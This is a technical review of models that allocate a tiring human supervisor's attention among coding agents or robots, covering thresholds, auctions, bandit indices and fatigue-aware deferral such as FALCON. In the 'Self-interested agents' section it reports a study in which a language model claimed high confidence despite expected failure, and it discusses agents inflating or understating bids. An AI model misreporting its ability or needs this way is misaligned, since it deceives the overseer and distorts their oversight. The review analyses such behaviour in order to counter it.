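### Pauses for a developer

In the running example, the backlog cannot exceed five requests, because each of the five agents stops sending requests while it waits for an answer. Pauses can still increase the number of answers. Suppose the developer takes 5 minutes per request when working without a break, but 3 minutes when starting at a utilisation of 0.7, with τ at 10 minutes. After each answer, utilisation takes about one minute to return to 0.7. If a request is always waiting, the developer gives about 15 answers an hour with these pauses and 12 without them.

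The pauses are worthwhile only if working without them would make each answer take more than about 4 minutes. A developer who slowed from 3 minutes to 3.5 would do better to work without pausing.

The pause also works only if the developer rests during it. The model counts any time without a request as rest, but someone who answers email in the gap may not recover at all. The developers interviewed by Long and colleagues filled idle time by opening more sessions, which would take away the rest the pause is meant to provide. A scheduler that has no data on this other work will underestimate utilisation and send requests too soon.

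### Working up to a limit

Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, let the modeller set a minimum and a maximum for utilisation instead of deriving a threshold from a speed curve. An operator has a fixed amount of time for a known number of similar tasks and aims to maximise the total reward. Spending longer on a task earns a higher reward, with diminishing returns.

The best plan is to work without rest until utilisation reaches the maximum, then alternate rest and work so that utilisation is back at the maximum at the end of each task. In one of the paper's examples, the operator has 8.8 units of time for three tasks, starts at a utilisation of 0.70 and may not exceed 0.85. The operator spends 2.77 units on each of the first two tasks, which raises utilisation to 0.85, then rests for 0.58 units, which lowers it to about 0.79. The third task takes 2.67 units and brings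 utilisation back to 0.85.

Rest works best late in the plan, because utilisation falls faster when it is high and the benefit of an early break has partly worn off by the time the operator nears the limit.

This operator works up to the maximum utilisation because utilisation below it has no effect on performance, so resting earlier would bring no benefit. The quality of the plan therefore depends on the chosen maximum. A manager who set it at 0.70, following the rule of thumb about busy time, would get a different plan, and the model cannot show which maximum is better.

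### How long to spend on each request

Bastopcu and Ulukus's operator handles every task, because the first moments spent on each are the most productive. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, reach a different conclusion by assuming that accuracy follows an S-curve. The operator has little chance of being right at first, then improves quickly, then levels off. In their example, the probability of a correct decision after t seconds is

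f(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − t)).

Suppose ten requests arrive and the operator has 30 seconds for all of them. An equal split gives each request 3 seconds and a 12% chance of a correct decision, so the expected number of correct decisions is 1.2. The best plan is to drop six requests and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, which gives each of those a 92% chance and raises the expected number to 3.7.

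In the example, a wrong decision or a dropped request carries no penalty, and a decision made without thought is almost never right. These assumptions may suit a search for an object in a camera image, but not a yes-or-no question, where ten coin tosses would give five correct answers on average. With coding agents, dropping a request could mean letting the agent decide. If the agents are right 60% of the time on their own, the six dropped requests add an average of 3.6 correct decisions. Dropping a request is much less attractive if it leaves an agent stopped for the rest of the day.

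Srivastava and colleagues also consider requests that lose value while they wait. If each of the ten requests loses 0.02 of a correct decision's value per second, then by their formula the operator should skip the first four, spend 6.8 seconds on the fifth, and spend gradually longer on each of the rest, up to 8.9 seconds on the last. The operator should spend less time on each request when the queue is long, because every waiting request is losing value. But below a certain length of time, a correct answer is so unlikely that the operator should skip the request.

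Srivastava, Surana and Bullo's later model, in *Adaptive Attention Allocation in Human-Robot Systems*, calculates which requests the operator should handle, how long to spend on each and how long to rest afterwards. Their example keeps utilisation between 0.5 and 0.9. Each request also has a minimum time, which is a U-shaped function of utilisation, so the plan does not require a tired operator to answer faster than they naturally would. The researchers had not yet tested the plan on people, and they warn that its parameters may vary widely between operators. The plan also depends on people following instructions about when to stop thinking, and a developer in the middle of a review may well ignore them.

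### Requests that get no answer

A busy supervisor may not respond to a request at all. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (Ward and Martins, 2016) models an operator who manages several drones and helps track a moving target on video. Software draws a region on the screen and asks the operator to record the target's position if the target is outside that region. The probability that the operator ignores the request depends on how many requests came in the last few time steps.

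An ignored request is lost rather than queued. It still adds to the operator's load, so it can make the next request more likely to fail too. Every question therefore has a downside, even if the modeller has not included a penalty for asking. Ward and Martins find that the software should ask only when the target is further from its estimated position than a threshold, and that this threshold should depend on the number of recent requests. A high threshold, shown as a large region on the screen, means fewer interruptions but a less precise estimate.

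Their proof for a region centred on the estimate applies only if the operator rarely ignores requests. In their 20-step example, the formula requires the probability of ignoring a request to be below about 2% at every level of load. For higher probabilities, their evidence is numerical, and a threshold was the best symmetric rule in every case they tried.

If a question arrives at a bad time and the supervisor ignores it, the agent may wait indefinitely, as some coding agents did when their developers missed an alert. A queue model would instead predict a late answer. Holding requests back reduces the risk of an indefinite wait, but the scheduler also has to track unanswered requests and resend them when the supervisor is likely to notice.

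### Urgent requests

Some requests cannot wait for the supervisor to recover. Crandall, Della Penna and colleagues warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that failing to attend to high-priority tasks in time can be catastrophic. Suppose an agent reports that a live system is failing while the supervisor's utilisation is 0.82. On Savla and Frazzoli's curve, with τ at 10 minutes, the supervisor would take 34 seconds to answer immediately. Waiting for utilisation to fall to 0.66 would take more than two minutes and save only 11 seconds of answering time, so the delay would benefit later requests but leave the failing system waiting longer for an answer.

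The scheduler can solve this by letting urgent requests ignore the threshold and go to the front of the queue. Holding back ordinary requests then helps the urgent ones. If the supervisor works without a pause, an urgent request waits about 30 seconds on average for the supervisor to finish the current answer, and its own answer takes 61 seconds, for a total of about 90 seconds. With a threshold of 0.66 for ordinary requests, the total falls to about 30 seconds because the supervisor is often free and always faster.

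Handling urgent requests promptly requires a rule that changes their order, because giving them more weight is not enough. Srivastava and colleagues include weights, deadlines that determine how quickly a request loses value, and mandatory requests that the operator may not drop. When a mandatory request comes up, the system recalculates the rest of the plan. But the operator still takes requests in order of arrival, so a mandatory request can wait behind several trivial ones.

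It may also require interruption. In *Optimal Real-Time Human Attention Allocation and Scheduling*, Yao and Wang schedule the attention of several people working with several robots, and their model covers both interruptible and non-interruptible tasks. In the running example, an urgent request that cannot interrupt waits up to 3 minutes for the developer to finish an ordinary answer, or up to 15 minutes if the developer has just begun a long review. Interrupting the review avoids that wait, but the developer has to recover the context afterwards.

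The exemption works only if urgent requests are rare. If every agent marks every request as urgent, the threshold never applies, and the supervisor is back to 59 answers an hour. Agents that raise trivial and serious problems with the same level of concern, as Hochstein's engineer complained, are poor judges of how urgent their requests are. A fixed list of events that count as urgent, such as a failure of the live system, makes it harder for agents to overstate urgency.

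## Auctioning the supervisor's help when its quality is uncertain

Agents that bid for the supervisor's next free slot need to know how likely the supervisor is to succeed, because the simple bid given earlier is value × (human success − agent success). Some systems treat the supervisor's success rate as known, and others estimate it as they go. It is harder to account for a rate that falls because the supervisor has been helping the agents that won earlier auctions.

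### Ranking robots in advance

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) allocates human operators to a fleet of delivery robots. Each robot travels through a series of waypoints. At each step it may reach the next waypoint, make no progress or enter a fault state, for example by getting stuck in a pothole. Only an operator can get a robot out of a fault state. An operator can also drive a robot that is working normally if this improves its chances. The system is given the probability of every outcome, with and without an operator.

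In principle, a computer could work out the best allocation for every combination of robot states. But on a route with eight stretches, each robot has 17 possible states: normal or faulty on each stretch, or finished. Four robots therefore have about 84,000 combinations, and nine have more than 100 billion.

Dahiya and colleagues avoid this by treating the problem as a *restless bandit*, in which a decision-maker chooses a few processes to work on while all of them keep changing. Each robot then gets its own score, the Whittle index, which is based on a hypothetical fee that the robot pays for every step of human help. With no fee, the robot accepts help whenever help improves its prospects, but if the fee is high enough, it does better alone. The index is the fee at which accepting help and working alone are equally good.

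For a one-off decision, the index equals the simple bid. The agent fixing a bug gains 3.0 from help, so a fee of 3.0 would make it indifferent between getting help and going without. The index is more useful when help takes several steps. Suppose one agent needs three steps of the supervisor's time to gain 6, and another needs one step to gain 4. If we ignore delays, the first agent would pay up to 2 per step and the second up to 4, so the supervisor should help the second agent first, even though its total gain is smaller.

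The system calculates each robot's index separately in advance, then sends operators to the robots with the highest positive indices. With nine robots and three operators, choosing an allocation took about two millionths of a second, compared with 62 seconds for a planner that looked two steps ahead. In tests with up to four robots and two operators, the value being minimised was at most 1.13 times the optimum. In larger simulations, the index also beat several simpler rules, and sending operators only to stuck robots did worst.

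The index makes sense only if raising the fee never changes a robot's best choice from going without help to getting it. With the discount factor used in the simulations, 940 of 1,000 random problems met this condition. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026), a review of the field, describes similar near-optimal results for sending repair workers to failing machines. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also ranks robots for human help by a score calculated separately for each robot, and assumes that all the humans follow the same fixed policy.

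Dahiya and colleagues likewise treat their operators as identical, with fixed success rates. If a long rescue tired the operator, the next robot's rescue would be less likely to succeed, and the system could no longer calculate each index separately.

### Bidding with a shared belief

*Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) models robots that share an operator whose ability to help is uncertain. It represents the operator's hidden traits, such as skill or attention level, by one or more numbers between 0 and 1. With a single trait θ, the operator's chance of success at a task might be 0.4 + 0.3θ. The robots share a belief about θ, consisting of a probability for each possible value.

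At every decision step, each robot calculates

bid = best expected reward if the human acts now − best expected reward if the robot acts now.

The controller assigns the human to the robot with the highest positive bid, and the other robots act alone. The winning robot observes whether the human succeeded, updates the belief by Bayes' rule and shares the result. Then all the robots bid again.

The expected rewards include those from later steps, so a robot estimates them by drawing a value of θ from the belief, simulating a sequence of actions and repeating this many times. It plans as if human help were always available to it and no other robot could change the belief. These assumptions would make long plans unreliable, so the robot simulates only a few steps ahead and values the rest of its route as if it had to finish without help.

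A small calculation shows why sharing the belief matters. Suppose all values of θ are equally likely at first. The human's chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9θ at a minor task and 0.05 + 0.8θ at a major one. The major task is worth 10, and its robot would succeed 40% of the time without help. The human's expected success rate at the major task is 45%, so the robot bids 10 × (0.45 − 0.40) = 0.5.

Now suppose the human tries the minor task before the robot with the major task bids. If the human succeeds, the average value of θ rises from 0.50 to 0.64, the expected success rate at the major task rises to 56%, and the robot bids 1.6. If the human fails, the average falls to 0.33, the expected success rate falls to 32%, and the robot does better alone. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected gain at the major task rises from 0.5 to about 0.9. The robot with the minor task would not count this improvement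 in its bid, because the other robot benefits.

Costen and colleagues therefore add a bonus for learning about the human. When a robot plans, it replaces the usual reward with

(1 − α) × task reward + α × expected fall in the variance of the belief.

Variance measures how spread out the belief is, and α determines how much learning counts. In the example, trying the minor task reduces the variance from 0.083 to an average of 0.061. Storing the belief as a polynomial lets the robots calculate its variance exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

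### Testing the bids in simulation

In one of Costen and colleagues' experiments, two robots had ten tasks each. Most of the first robot's tasks had low rewards but revealed a lot about the human, while a few of the second robot's tasks had high rewards and depended heavily on the human's ability. The bidding system took two minutes per decision, while a solver that planned for both robots jointly took 10.5 minutes.

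The two methods performed equally well when α was between 0.4 and 0.6. With a lower α, the robots learned too little about the human, and with a higher α, they used too much of the human's help for learning. Adding a third robot raised the joint solver's time to about 193 minutes, so the main advantage of separate bids is that they remain practical with larger teams.

The other experiment compared the auction with the index rule of Dahiya and colleagues. Four robots travelled through a simulated city, each along a path of eight segments, and needed the human's help whenever they got stuck. All rewards were negative, so closer to zero is better. The robots' average reward was −132.07 with the auction and −200.44 with the index rule, so the auction reduced the average penalty by about a third. The auction also did better on a grid with two to eight robots.

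This gap mainly measures the harm from wrong assumptions about the human. The index rule requires known success rates, but the experiment drew the true rates at random and hid them. The rule took about 15 seconds to calculate a fixed policy, while the auction gave each robot two minutes for every bid and learned from every answer. A version of the index that updated its success rates during the run would have been harder to beat. The auction still won even with much less computing time, so the longer calculation does not explain its lead.

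### When the hidden traits change

In these experiments, the human's traits are unknown but stay fixed during a run, so the simulated operator never gets more tired. Costen and colleagues cite fatigue in their motivation as a reason why people differ, but they leave operators whose performance can change during execution to future work.

If the agents treat the supervisor's success rate as fixed, their estimate adapts slowly when the rate changes, because old reviews count as much as new ones. Suppose they start with no idea of the rate, and the supervisor gets 54 of the first 60 reviews right, which puts the estimate at 0.89. If the supervisor tires and gets only 13 of the next 20 right, the estimate falls to 0.83, although the current rate is 0.65. The agent writing tests, which succeeds 70% of the time alone on a task worth 8, still bids about 1.0, when the correct bid is −0.4. A running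 average that gives the latest result a weight of 0.1 would have fallen to about 0.68 by then, below the agent's own success rate, so the agent would stop asking for help.

The bonus for learning has a similar problem. It shrinks towards zero as the belief about the supervisor's accuracy narrows, so the robots have less and less reason to check whether the supervisor has changed. Keeping the bonus high would help them notice a change, but it would also send the supervisor more requests. If accuracy depends on load, questions that the robots ask only to measure the supervisor's accuracy can lower it.

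### Search, ask or keep working

In the model of Wang and colleagues, an agent that shares an intermittently available human can search for missing information itself, ask the human or do other work. While its question is pending, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The model penalises each period of delay by an amount that depends on the task's urgency, and it also penalises searching, sending a question and answering it.

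Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the information may not be in the records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it is there, and each search finds it half the time if it is. The chance of success is 30% on the first search, 21% on the second and 14% on the third. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples with these probabilities, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty for sending a question is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if the penalty is 8.

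Having other work to do can make an agent ask for help sooner, because it can carry on with that work while it waits. An agent with nothing else to do wastes the time it spends waiting, so it may be better off searching first. In one example, adding one unit of work raises the probability that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent behaves optimally in both cases.

Letting agents withdraw questions can have the same effect. In the same example, it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but again raises the probability of a human answer from 50% to 75%. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers should not judge agents by how rarely they ask. That advice is sound if every answer has the same fixed cost, as in their model. If the supervisor tires, however, the additional answers could easily cost more than the 0.05 saved.

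### Why separate bids can give the wrong order

Wang and colleagues' proof that no agent-by-agent score is always optimal rests on a small example. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search would find its missing information 75% of the time. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance of a successful search. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the human can resolve it. The human is always available and answers one question per period. The expected total cost depends on which question the human answers first:

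| Answered first | Only A and B waiting | A, B and C waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B | 6.135 | 7.360 |
| C | – | 7.860 |

With two tasks, the human should answer A first because it is more urgent. With three, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting for the human. The human should instead answer B while A's agent searches, since the search will probably succeed and leave the human free to answer C. A and B are the same in both cases, so no fixed scores for them can give the right order in both.

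A bid that an agent calculates from its own situation is a score of this kind. The index of Dahiya and colleagues and the bids of Costen and colleagues also leave out what the other robots need. However, the proof rules out only a score that is always optimal. In the example, choosing the wrong task is 0.6% worse than the optimum with two tasks and 3.9% worse with three. Wang and colleagues accept that approximate scores can still be useful, including those that respond to a shared price for attention.

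### The pairwise price of attention

Their own method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, puts a price on sharing the human. For each pair of tasks, it calculates

price = cost when both share one human − cost of each with its own human.

If neither task has other work left and only the human can resolve them, the price is the lower of the two delay costs divided by the probability that the human is available. Suppose the delay costs are 4 and 1 per period and the human is available half the time. The human answers the more urgent question first, and the other waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

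The policy chooses its next action by estimating the cost of each possible next state. It sums the costs the tasks would have if each had its own human, then adds the price for every pair of tasks. The estimate is exact when at most two questions remain unresolved. In the three-task example, one answer leaves at most two questions, so the policy correctly begins with B. When no search can succeed, Wang and colleagues prove that the policy costs at most twice the optimum.

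They tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 1.87% above it in the worst case. It reduced costs by an average of 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% compared with searching once before asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order.

Those three rules are easy to beat because they barely plan. A better baseline is a policy that plans each task carefully but ignores the other tasks' need for the human. Compared with this policy, pricing the human's attention saved only 1.1% on average, although it saved 17.4% in one case. In larger simulations, the saving grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. For a developer with four agents, good decisions about when to search may therefore matter more than the price of attention.

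The policy also needs a good estimate of how often the human is available. When Wang and colleagues underestimated this availability by 0.2, the policy's average gap from the optimum rose to 0.74%, larger than the 0.53% gap of the policy that ignored the other tasks.

In a case study on purchasing, each language-model agent had four suppliers to choose from and had to pick the cheapest one that could deliver in time. The agent did not know the deadline, but it could ask a scripted human or search six documents that might contain it. The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly, so the policies differed only in cost. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, although it tied with two other policies when the human was always available and searching was expensive.

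The price mattered most when the human was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive. In that case, the policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with planning each task separately, close to the 9.4% the model predicted. The saving varied widely among the ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27.2%.

In both the model and the case study, every answer is correct and takes one period. The pairwise price therefore measures only the delay that one question causes another, and would be the same whether the supervisor was fresh or exhausted.

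### Adding the cost of tiring the supervisor

A load-dependent supervisor adds a different cost, because each review makes later reviews less likely to be right. Suppose a review lowers the supervisor's chance of success by 0.01 on each of the next ten reviews, and each of those concerns a task worth 8. The expected loss is

10 × 8 × 0.01 = 0.8.

An agent should get help only if its bid exceeds this amount. The bug fix, with a bid of 3.0, has a net gain of 2.2, and the tests, with a bid of 1.6, have a net gain of 0.8. Suppose a third agent is writing documentation worth 5 and would succeed 80% of the time alone. The supervisor would succeed 90% of the time, so the agent bids 5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.5. The net gain from help would be −0.3, so the agent should continue alone even if the supervisor is free.

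The harm that a review does to later reviews is separate from the effect of existing tiredness on the bids. If earlier reviews have already reduced the supervisor's success rate from 0.90 to 0.80, the bids are 2.0 for the bug fix and 0.8 for the tests. After the agents pay for the harm to later reviews, the net gains are 1.2 and zero. A system that updates the success rate but ignores this harm still asks for help too often, and one that charges for the harm without updating the success rate overestimates what the help is worth.

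If every review is equally tiring, the attention cost works like a minimum bid and doesn't change the order of the bids. The order can change when some reviews are more tiring than others. Suppose reviewing the bug fix is four times as tiring as an ordinary review. Its attention cost is then 3.2 and its net gain is −0.2, so the supervisor should review the tests instead.

The cost also depends on the reviews still to come. With only five left in the day, it drops to 0.4 and the documentation request becomes worthwhile. If the fatigue curve flattens out, the cost is also low for an exhausted supervisor, because another review can hardly reduce the success rate further. By then, the success rate should be low enough to keep most agents from bidding.

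The minimum bid depends on the expected number of later reviews, but it also changes that number. Suppose four of the ten later reviews are for agents that bid only 0.5. A minimum bid of 0.8 would exclude those agents and leave six reviews. With six reviews, however, the minimum bid would be 0.48, and the excluded agents would qualify again. The modeller therefore has to calculate the minimum bid and the expected number of reviews together.

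A full bid would also subtract the loss from delay. If two other agents are waiting and each loses 0.1 per minute, they lose 0.6 in total while the supervisor spends 3 minutes on another question. Adding the 0.8 for lost accuracy gives 1.4, so a bid of 1.6 would only just be worthwhile.

### Related auctions

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no auction in which agents bid for a supervisor's help with bids that depend on the supervisor's load. In the bid intercession of Guillet and colleagues, an operator can change robots' bids, but the robots do not bid for the operator's time.

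*Fatigue-Aware Sub-Second Combinatorial Auctions for Dynamic Cycle Allocation in Human–Robot Collaborative Assembly* (Urrea, 2025) offers the closest match to a human term that changes with work. A simulated worker and a robot arm bid for assembly tasks ten times a second, and the worker's bid depends equally on current fatigue and task complexity. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the auction increased active work cycles per minute by 20% compared with a fixed division of labour and reduced fatigue per cycle by 4%. However, the auction allocates tasks between the worker and the robot rather than the worker's attention among agents, and fatigue in the model only rises.

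*Sustainable Multi-Agent Crowdsourcing via Physics-Informed Bandits* (Banerjee, 2026) simulates workers who tire when a central system gives them tasks and recover when it doesn't. Beyond a burnout threshold, their chance of success falls to a tenth of its normal level. A worker's price rises with recent demand, much as the price of attention should. However, the system has 100 workers, so it can rest a tired one by choosing another. To rest a single supervisor, it would have to make the agents wait or let them decide alone.

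Online advertising offers the closest mathematical model. *DynamAuction* (2026) simulates auctions in which showing someone an advertisement temporarily reduces the value of showing them another. In one version, the value falls to a tenth immediately after a display and recovers to about 80% after five units of time if no other display follows. A bidder should bid less when many auctions are about to follow, because winning now reduces the value of all of them. The same reasoning applies to a supervisor at the start of a busy morning, but the numbers come from a simulated audience and don't measure how quickly a reviewer recovers.

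### Overconfident agents

An agent that overestimates its own ability bids too little for help. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to agents based on three models that newer ones have since replaced. After each task, another agent based on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the probability that it was correct. The estimates were far too high. The last two columns of this table add the bids that would follow for a task worth 10, with a supervisor who succeeds 90% of the time:

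| Model | Actual success | Estimated success | Correct bid | Bid from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 5.5 | 1.7 |

The agent that most needs help would bid the least. If the supervisor's success rate dropped to 65%, the agents based on Gemini and GPT would stop bidding, although both would still gain from help.

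Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate during the work fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, and fell somewhat more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. In an auction based on these estimates, an agent near the end of its work would outbid one near the beginning, whether or not it needed more help.

A statistical correction based on past results can make the average estimate match the actual success rate. Such a correction nearly eliminated the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it doesn't show which tasks will fail. The reviewing agents rated a successful task above a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training may help more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents on the final outcomes of their attempts and reports that a weak agent's confidence can become a reliable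 early signal of success.

### Self-interested agents

Agents may also misstate their needs on purpose. Costen and colleagues' robots cooperate, so they have no reason to lie about their bids. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. When the researchers told a language model in this role that it would probably fail a task, it reported high confidence 56% of the time. An agent with this incentive would bid too little for the supervisor's help, because asking for help would reveal its weakness.

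An agent has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate its bid, if its reward depends only on its own task and help costs it nothing. The agent writing documentation could bid 5 instead of 0.5 and take the supervisor's help from the agent fixing the bug. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) finds that ignoring such exaggeration does the most harm when a resource is moderately scarce. When it is very scarce, even agents that report high demand receive little, which limits what they can gain by exaggerating.

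Charging the winner can remove the incentive to exaggerate. According to *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026), honest reporting is an agent's best strategy if raising its report never lowers its chance of winning and the winner pays the lowest report that would still have won. Suppose one agent reports a value of 3.0 for help with a bug fix and another reports 1.6 for help with tests. The agent fixing the bug wins and pays 1.6. If the agent writing tests raised its report to 4.0, it would win but pay 3.0 for help worth 1.6 to it, a loss of 1.4.

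The payment can include a price for the supervisor's attention. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) awards each item to the agent with the highest reported value after subtracting a price for the resources it uses. With a suitable payment, an agent that considers only the current round has no reason to lie, but one that plans ahead might lie to influence later prices.

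These payments work only if agents value whatever they pay with, such as a limited budget of credits for the supervisor's time. They also don't correct honest overconfidence, since an agent that expects to succeed 61% of the time will bid on that basis. A controller could instead calculate the bids from each agent's record on similar tasks, so that lying and overconfidence would matter less. With the 27% success rate in the table, Claude Opus 4.5's bid would be 6.3 instead of 2.9. But the controller would need enough checked results for each kind of task, and it would miss anything unusual that only the agent knows about the current task.

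## Handing decisions to a supervisor who tires

A handoff rule determines whether a case should go to the supervisor, while an auction ranks the agents competing for the supervisor's next free slot. Static learning to defer compares the machine's chance of being right with a fixed figure for the supervisor's, so for a given case it makes the same decision at the start of the day as after sixty reviews.

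### Comparing current chances of being right

Mou and colleagues derive the rule for a human whose accuracy depends on time. For a case x at time t, let h(x, t) be the human's chance of being right, and let a(x) be the machine's chance of being right with its most likely answer. If the machine keeps the case, the chance of an error is 1 − a(x). If the human gets it, the chance of an error is 1 − h(x, t). The system makes the fewest errors if it hands over the case when

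h(x, t) ≥ a(x).

Only the left side changes with time, because Mou and colleagues assume the task stays the same. The agent succeeds 70% of the time alone, so it should hand its tests to a developer in the morning, when the developer is right 90% of the time, but not in the late afternoon, when that falls to 65%.

As with other models that hold attention constant, a fixed rule does no harm if the human's accuracy never crosses the machine's.

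### When each handoff affects the next

This rule is the best possible if the human's accuracy changes regardless of what the system does, for example with the time of day. But if each case tires the human, the rule ignores the resulting loss of accuracy on later cases.

Suppose a supervisor is right 95% of the time on the first case, and each case handled lowers that figure by 10 points. Three easy cases arrive, then three hard ones:

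| Case | Agent alone | Comparing current chances | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 0.80 | supervisor, 0.95 | agent, 0.80 |
| Easy 2 | 0.80 | supervisor, 0.85 | agent, 0.80 |
| Easy 3 | 0.80 | agent, 0.80 | agent, 0.80 |
| Hard 1 | 0.40 | supervisor, 0.75 | supervisor, 0.95 |
| Hard 2 | 0.40 | supervisor, 0.65 | supervisor, 0.85 |
| Hard 3 | 0.40 | supervisor, 0.55 | supervisor, 0.75 |
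| Expected correct | 3.60 | 4.55 | 4.95 |

Handing over the first easy case gains 0.15 on that case but loses 0.10 on each of the three hard ones. The supervisor should therefore not get the easy cases, even while fresh. The corrected rule is to hand over a case only if

h(ρ) − a(x) ≥ V(ρ) − V(ρ + 1).

Here ρ is the number of cases the supervisor has already handled, and V(ρ) is the expected number of correct decisions on the remaining cases under the best plan. The right side is how much tiring the supervisor reduces that expected number, which was the minimum bid in the auction.

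Planning matters in this example because the cases differ. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) considers options whose reward falls each time they are chosen. In that setting, always choosing the option with the highest current reward is optimal. Likewise, if all six cases were equally hard for the agent, comparing current chances would be enough. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) shows that always choosing the highest current reward can fail badly when rewards fall with time as well as with use. For example, one reviewer might go home at noon, while a slightly better one stays all day but tires with every case. Always choosing the better reviewer would exhaust that person by noon, when the other is about to leave.

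The simple rule can also fail when the supervisor needs to warm up. On the third of Zhang and colleagues' example curves, the supervisor's accuracy starts at 0.80 and rises to 0.90 after ten cases. If the agent's accuracy is 0.85 on every case, the rule never hands over the first case, so the supervisor never warms up.

### How FALCON plans ahead

Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, uses the fatigue curve described earlier to plan ahead. It models a session as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a sequence of decisions in which each can change the situation for the next and some total must stay within limits.

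The state consists of the current case and the expert's accumulated workload, (x, ρ). After each case, the workload changes as follows:

- ρ becomes ρ + 1 if the human decides,
- ρ stays the same if the AI decides.

The system earns a reward of 1 for each correct final answer. The share of cases sent to the human, H, must stay between a lower and an upper limit. With limits of 0.55 and 0.65, for example, the AI decides about 40% of cases alone. Zhang and colleagues call the AI's share *coverage*.

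Training turns the limits into penalties. In a shortened notation, the system maximises

expected reward − λᵤ × max(0, H − upper limit) − λₗ × max(0, lower limit − H).

The weights λᵤ and λₗ adjust automatically during training. If the system sends the human too many cases, λᵤ grows in proportion to the excess, which penalises further handoffs more heavily. If it sends too few, λₗ grows instead. The designer can therefore set a target for human involvement without searching by hand for the penalty that produces it.

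The system learns from simulated sessions using *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. PPO makes a decision more likely if it led to a better result than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The policy is a neural network that takes in the image and the workload and keeps a memory of the session. It outputs the probability of a handoff, and estimates the future reward and how many more cases the human will handle.

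Each simulated session uses one of the randomly drawn fatigue curves described earlier, so the policy has to work for many kinds of expert.

The training also discounts future rewards by 1% per case. A correct answer 100 cases later counts about 37% as much as one now, so FALCON somewhat undervalues keeping the expert fresh for the end of a long session.

### FALCON's results

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images: everyday photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100), slides of colon tissue (Chaoyang), photographs labelled with emotions (Flickr10K) and microscope images of collagen fibres (MiceBone). A session had 200 images for CIFAR-100 and 100 for each of the others.

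They compared it with four methods that assume a fixed expert. One-stage learning to defer trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, and the two-stage version trains them separately. L2D-Pop and EA-L2D estimate a new expert's abilities from a sample of that person's answers.

FALCON was generally the most accurate method at every level of coverage on all four datasets. The following figures are areas under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which is roughly the average accuracy across all levels, in per cent:

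| Dataset | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0 | 71.0 (L2D-Pop) |
| Chaoyang | 84.1 | 83.2 (one-stage) |
| Flickr10K | 64.4 | 63.3 (EA-L2D) |
| MiceBone | 86.1 | 84.6 (one-stage) |

They also tested FALCON on CIFAR-100 with three specific fatigue patterns, without retraining it:

| Simulated expert | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.7 | 77.3 |
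| Normal fatigue | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Rapid fatigue | 71.7 | 67.5 |

The steady expert is a demanding test of generalisation because every expert in the CIFAR-100 training sessions had a curve that declined towards 40% to 50%. When Zhang and colleagues retrained all the methods for this expert, FALCON's lead shrank to 0.8 points, compared with 3.8 points under normal fatigue and 5.0 under rapid fatigue. A designer whose supervisors barely tire can therefore use a simpler method and lose little.

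Dividing the work between the expert and the AI was better than giving all of it to either one only when the expert tired. This is consistent with the fatigue curve, because an expert who handles 80 of 200 images stops before the worst of the decline in accuracy.

FALCON also performed best on the Chaoyang images when the expert's performance followed a decline that an earlier study had measured in mammogram readers, although the expert's answers were still simulated.

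The reason FALCON does better is less clear. In the simulation, an expert's accuracy depends on how many cases they have handled, not on which cases those are, so an expert who handles 40 cases in a session gets the same number right on average, whichever 40 they are and whenever they arrive. At a given coverage, FALCON's lead must therefore come mainly from picking the cases that the classifier is likely to get wrong. The same is true of the six-case example, where the supervisor's first three answers contribute 2.55 correct decisions whichever cases they are used on, and the better plan uses them on the hard ones. Saving a hard case for a fresh expert would help further only if fatigue reduced accuracy more on hard cases than on easy ones, an effect the simulation leaves out.

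Zhang and colleagues gave the one-stage method the same kind of memory as FALCON to test whether memory explained FALCON's advantage. The added memory improved the method's results when the AI handled most cases and worsened them when the human did, and FALCON performed better throughout. But the two methods were also trained differently. Training FALCON in the same way with an expert who never tires, then testing it on experts who do, would show more directly how much the fatigue curve contributes.

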